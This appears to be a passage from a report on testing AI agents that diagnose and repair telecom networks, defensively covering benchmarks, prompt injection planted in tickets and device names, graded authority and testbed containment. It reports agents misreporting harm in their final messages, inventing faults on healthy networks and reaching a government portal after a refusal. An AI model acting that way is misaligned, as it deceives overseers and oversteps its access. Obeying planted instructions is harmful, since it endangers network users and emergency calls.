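Configuration tasks require an agent to change the network. *NetConfArena* (Liu, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tested eight combinations of model and reasoning mode on 480 of these tasks. The agents typed commands into emulated routers running a manufacturer's own software, and hidden tests checked the network's behaviour. The best agent, which used DeepSeek-V4-Pro, passed 85.2% of the tasks. With extra reasoning switched on, the same model passed only 73.8%, partly because it sometimes submitted a task without trying any configuration. In another failed run, an agent replaced the network addresses it had been given with its own scheme, so its settings were consistent with each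 other but wrong for that network.

*Benchmarking LLM-Guided Control-Plane Policies for Backend Fault Isolation in HAProxy* (2026) tests a narrower task, in which a model removes faulty servers from a group that shares traffic. In 224 runs, about 9% of the servers the models removed were healthy, and the models missed about 21% of the faulty ones. *FaulT-Bench* (Tseng, Bogahawatta and colleagues, 2026) tests what happens when the report of a fault is wrong.

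| Benchmark | Size | Main result | Evidence of harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| NetArena (Zhou and colleagues) | 9,250 tasks | Best agent under 60% correct | About 65% of runs broke a safety rule |
| NIKA (Wang and colleagues) | 640 incidents, 150 used | Best agent found 55.3% of root causes | Not measured for repairs |
| NetConfArena (Liu and colleagues) | 480 tasks | Best agent passed 85.2% | Not measured |
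| HAProxy test | 224 runs | Exactly the right servers removed in 66.5% of runs | About 9% of removed servers were healthy |
| FaulT-Bench (Tseng and colleagues) | 200 scenarios | Average score of 0.93 out of 1 on accurate tickets | A fault reported in 17% of answered runs on healthy networks |

The scores cannot be compared because the tasks and models differ. None of these tests measures whether an emergency call connects, so an operator would have to add that check.

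Operators can also try agents on a shared testbed that GSMA, an association of mobile operators, has opened to its members. The AI company NetoAI built it, with ten language models and four agents, for network planning, capacity, fault-finding and overall management. Members can compare how models handle the same telecom task before buying one. GSMA's announcement doesn't list scores, harmful actions or pass marks, and NetoAI sells AI products to telecom companies, so an operator should test with its own incidents and safety limits.

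### False reports and vague tickets

Tseng and colleagues wrote tickets for 72 scenarios in which the network was healthy. One ticket reported that a router kept dropping out, although it was working normally. Three agents investigated the tickets. They usually found that the reported symptom was absent, but sometimes kept looking until they found a harmless condition they could present as the cause.

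SADE, the agent with the most detailed troubleshooting procedures, reported a fault in 24% of its answered runs on healthy networks. Claude Code, which used the same underlying model without those procedures, did so in 11%. The procedures may have given SADE more possible faults to look for.

Tseng and colleagues also rewrote each ticket without changing the network.

| Style of false ticket | Answered runs that reported a fault |
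|---|---|
| Technical, with a suspected cause | 17% |
| Non-technical, certain of a cause | 16% |
| Non-technical, unsure of the cause | 35% |
| The same, without addresses or device names | 47% |

They conclude that details an agent can check matter more than the writer's confidence. The last two rows support this, but the jump from 16% to 35% is harder to interpret. Both of those tickets contained the same addresses and device names, but removing the certainty also made the accusation vaguer, so the experiment does not fully separate the effect of certainty from the effect of vagueness. Most of the jump came from Claude Code, whose rate rose from 7% to 51%.

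All of the vague tickets were false, but a vague ticket can also be true. The owner of the house behind the hill might correctly report only that "the phone sometimes has no signal at night". An agent that checked the cell during the day would find it working and might close the ticket. If a supplier improved its agent using only false vague tickets, the agent could learn to dismiss true ones. An operator's test should therefore contain both true and false vague tickets, with some faults that appear only at certain hours.

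Testers should also run each scenario several times. In FaulT-Bench, 8% of the scores for the same agent on the same scenario changed by at least half of the full scale between runs. Another language model did the scoring. Using a model as the scorer is reasonable for judging a written explanation, but a safety gate should use direct measurements where possible, such as whether a test call connects.

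### A correct result can hide an outage

Many configuration tests check the network only after the agent has finished. Suppose routers A and B carry calls to an answering centre. A sends its calls through B, which has the only link to the centre in use. The agent must move all the calls to a spare link at A so that engineers can repair B's link.

If the agent changes A first, calls from A use the spare link, and B can then send its calls through A. If it changes B first, B sends calls to A while A still sends them to B, so the calls loop between the two and never reach the centre. The loop disappears once the agent changes A as well, and the final configuration is the same in both cases.

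The loop could last almost a minute. In NIKA, GPT-5 took an average of 359 seconds and seven steps for each incident, or about 51 seconds a step. At that speed, if an agent changed B in one step and A in the next, the loop would block every call through both routers until the second change.

Liu and colleagues publish a complete run that contains a similar mistake. The task was to stop one router, Eason, from reaching a group of addresses. In its fifth turn, the agent applied the restriction in the wrong place. A check three turns later showed that another router, Aria, had lost its route to those addresses, while Eason could still reach them. The change had also overwritten an earlier, correct setting. The agent detected the errors, reversed the change in its tenth turn and later passed every hidden test.

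The run counts as a success, and the agent's ability to correct itself is valuable. On a live network, however, users behind Aria would have lost part of their service before the agent corrected its mistake. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their tests do not cover temporary routing problems, and that a configuration could pass while breaking something outside the task.

NetArena checks safety after every step, so it would detect the loop between A and B if the agent changed them in separate steps. It could miss the loop if the agent sent both changes in one action and B's took effect first. A better test sends small packets across the network several times a second and places test calls while the agent works. NIKA already records delay and lost packets during each diagnosis, so a similar test of repairs could use the same measurements. The pass limit should apply to the longest interruption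 on any route, not the network's average.

### Instructions hidden in network data

An agent receives both its instructions and its evidence as text, and it may confuse the two. For example, an attacker could write in a customer ticket that engineers have already approved shutting down a certain cell. Device names, log messages and repair manuals can also contain instructions. This attack, called indirect prompt injection, does not require access to the agent itself.

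To test whether an agent obeys instructions planted in the data it reads, engineers can run each incident twice, with and without a planted instruction, and count how often the agent issues the planted command. They should plant the instruction in every source the agent reads, because a filter on tickets won't catch one hidden in a device name. They should also measure how many real faults the agent still repairs, since an agent that ignored all tickets would resist instructions planted there but miss the faults that tickets report.

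*NetInjectBench* (2026) recommends that, just before a high-impact command runs, the system check it against trusted change records, maintenance hours and a list of permitted devices. If the records are missing or do not match the command, the agent should collect more evidence or open a ticket for staff. A warning in the agent's instructions can be an extra defence but should not be the final safeguard.

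This is good advice for planned work, but an urgent repair usually has no change record. For such repairs, the operator can approve a few recovery actions in advance, such as waking a sleeping cell that has a working link to the core. An attacker could then trick the agent into wasting electricity, but not into switching off the only cell a caller can still reach.

### Widening an agent's authority in steps

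*Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues, 2026) reviews research on agents that run networks and computer systems. It finds fairly strong evidence for agents that retrieve information and help with diagnosis, but much less for agents that change configurations or operate without approval. It therefore recommends specifying, for each level of authority, which tools an agent may use to read, which it may use to make changes, and which checks it cannot bypass.

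The table applies this idea to an agent that repairs faults. The numbers are examples.

| Authority | What the agent may do | Evidence needed for more authority |
|---|---|---|
| Read only | Inspect alarms, measurements and settings | In 500 test incidents, 200 of them with no fault, it reaches the right conclusion in 95% of each group |
| Recommend | Propose exact commands, which staff may carry out themselves | In three months, no proposal would have blocked emergency calls |
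| Act with approval | Carry out commands after a person approves them | For one type of repair, 3,000 approved actions cause no harm, and staff corrected none beforehand |
| Act within limits | Carry out that type of repair alone, on a fixed number of devices at a time | None; one harmful action returns the repair to the previous level |

At the second level, staff can also record the proposals without using them, which amounts to shadow mode. The 3,000 actions at the third level would put an upper bound of about 1 in 1,000 on the rate of harm, at 95% confidence, if the actions were independent. The corrections matter because an action that a person fixed before approval provides little evidence of what the agent would have done alone.

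An agent would therefore gain authority first over common repairs, such as restarting a frozen base station. It might never collect 3,000 examples of a rare repair, such as rerouting a region's emergency calls, so a person would still have to approve those. This is sensible because rare repairs also tend to be the ones staff and designers understand least.

Approval works only if the approver has reliable information. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026) recreated reported incidents with AI agents in simulated environments. In 77 of 136 harmful sessions with Gemini 3.5 Flash and 18 of 49 with GPT-5.6-luna, the agent's final message omitted or denied the harm. These agents were not running telecom networks, but the result is a good reason to show approvers the exact commands and independent measurements alongside the agent's summary. Sharma's proposed graded guardrail could then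 determine which commands need one approver and which need more.

A new model version, like a retrained app, has to pass its tests again before it is given the same authority over the network. Many operators will rent their models from an outside company, so the contract should fix the version and require notice of any change. Changes to the agent's instructions or tools also require retesting, since a new tool can give the same model more power.

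### Agents in production

Alibaba's BiAn helps engineers find faulty devices in the company's cloud network. According to Wang and colleagues, it identified the right device in 95.5% of 357 incidents, missing about 16. It did much better than GPT-5, which scored 68.7% in NIKA, perhaps because BiAn has a specialised design and uses records of past incidents. But the two tests used different incidents, so the comparison cannot show how much the design helped.

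BiAn assists people, who can reject a wrong answer. Wang and colleagues report that large providers resolve more than 200 incidents a week by hand. If an agent with BiAn's accuracy handled 200 incidents a week without supervision, it would start work on the wrong device about nine times. Whether that caused harm would depend on the repair it attempted, which the accuracy figure does not measure.

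Meta's Confucius uses several agents for a wider range of network management tasks. Wang and colleagues cite it as evidence that such systems can work in production, but note that Confucius and BiAn were both tested in closed settings without public data. Outsiders therefore cannot repeat the tests or find out which kinds of incident the systems handle badly.

*First Demonstration of Multi-Agent LLM System for Million-Scale Optical Link Management* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes agents that manage faults across millions of optical links in data centres. The team, which includes engineers from Baidu, reports over 60% fewer fault incidents. On ten weeks of field data, the system had an F1 score of 97.7%. F1 combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of faults that the system finds. A high score means that both are high, but F1 gives missed faults and false alarms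 equal weight, although a missed fault on a link that carries emergency calls would be much worse than a false alarm.

*Autonomous Incident Resolution at Hyperscale* (2026) describes a system that also carries out repairs. It reports zero critical incidents and that automatic rollbacks, needed in "a small percentage" of attempts, all finished in time. The strength of the evidence from zero incidents depends on the number of attempts. By the method used earlier for test calls, 100 repairs without a critical incident would rule out only rates above 3%, while 10,000 would rule out rates above 0.03%.

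An operator needs detailed records to learn from its failures. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* could not reproduce 12 incidents, mostly because the reports left out what led the agent to the harmful step. Reports seldom included the model's version, its instructions or the data it had just read. The operator should store all of these with each command, where the agent cannot edit them.

### Keeping the test away from the live network

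In 2026 several AI developers disclosed that agents under evaluation had reached real systems outside the test. TelecomTV's *Autonomous networks are one thing* mentions an AI system that accessed an Australian government portal after its first request was refused. An agent that repairs networks may be especially likely to do this, because its task is to find a way around blocked connections and it can mistake a safety barrier set up by testers for another fault.

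Telecom testbeds often have links to live networks, because engineers want recent measurements and real equipment. A copied configuration may also contain passwords and addresses that work on the original router. If the agent can reach that router, a command meant for the copy could change the live one. An agent can do harm even with a correct test, for instance by repeatedly calling a real answering centre to check its repair.

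The safest design copies live data into the testbed through a one-way connection. Engineers should replace every password in the copy and send test calls to a simulated answering centre. If the language model runs on another company's computers, the testbed needs one outside connection, which should pass through a relay that accepts only requests to that model.

Before the agent's first run, the testbed should pass a separate containment test. A simple program on the agent's machine should try to reach live routers, the management network and the internet, and every attempt should fail. Staff should repeat the test after each change to the testbed. During a run, monitoring equipment outside the agent's control should cut the connection as soon as it detects traffic to an unapproved address.

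An agent in shadow mode cannot be fully separated from the live network, because it has to read live data. The equipment must therefore enforce the limits on what the agent can do. NetConfArena instructs agents in writing to use only read-only commands for their checks, which is adequate in an emulator. On a live network, the agent's account should be unable to change anything. The equipment should also limit how many queries the agent can send, because too many read-only queries can slow a busy router.

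### How operators are responding

Operators are continuing with agents while looking for better evidence that they can control them. According to TelecomTV, a survey by TM Forum and IBM found that 72% of communication companies considered their AI trustworthy, but only 14% could produce evidence for it. In October 2026 TM Forum announced a certificate for trustworthy AI with ten founding operators. The certificate covers policy, people, processes and technical controls. Guy Lupo, who leads this work, argues that a network can reach Level 4 autonomy without being trusted, and that operators must be able to reconstruct what an agent did and why.

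Such a certificate could encourage better records and clearer limits. It would be more useful for safety if it also required results from tests like those above, since a company with a good policy can still have an agent that cuts off calls during a repair. At a TM Forum event in Dallas, the winning team demonstrated a system that stops simulated network operations when they exceed set limits and asks a person to decide. An operator could try the same control in its own testbed by deliberately making an agent exceed a limit.

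T-Mobile's John Saw says the company is investing more in monitoring and reacting to AI. AT&T's Jeremy Legg warns that agents and outside software suppliers create security risks that no operator can solve alone.

The Norwegian operator Telenor also uses advanced models for testing. Terje Jensen, its head of business security, says the models found several software weaknesses, though not all were serious or exploitable. He values their ability to try very unlikely scenarios, where "a human might say, 'Oh, that will never happen.'" Telenor is also asking its suppliers for early warning of weaknesses and reviewing its crisis plans.

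Telenor tests for security flaws, but the same approach could extend the engineers' list of scenarios for a network app or agent. A model could propose hundreds of combinations, such as a slow clock, a failed neighbour and a misleading ticket on the same night. A simulator would run them, and engineers would examine the failures. They should not discard a scenario just because it sounds improbable, since running it takes little computing. Engineers should also contain the testing model, because it can fail in the same ways as the agent it tests.
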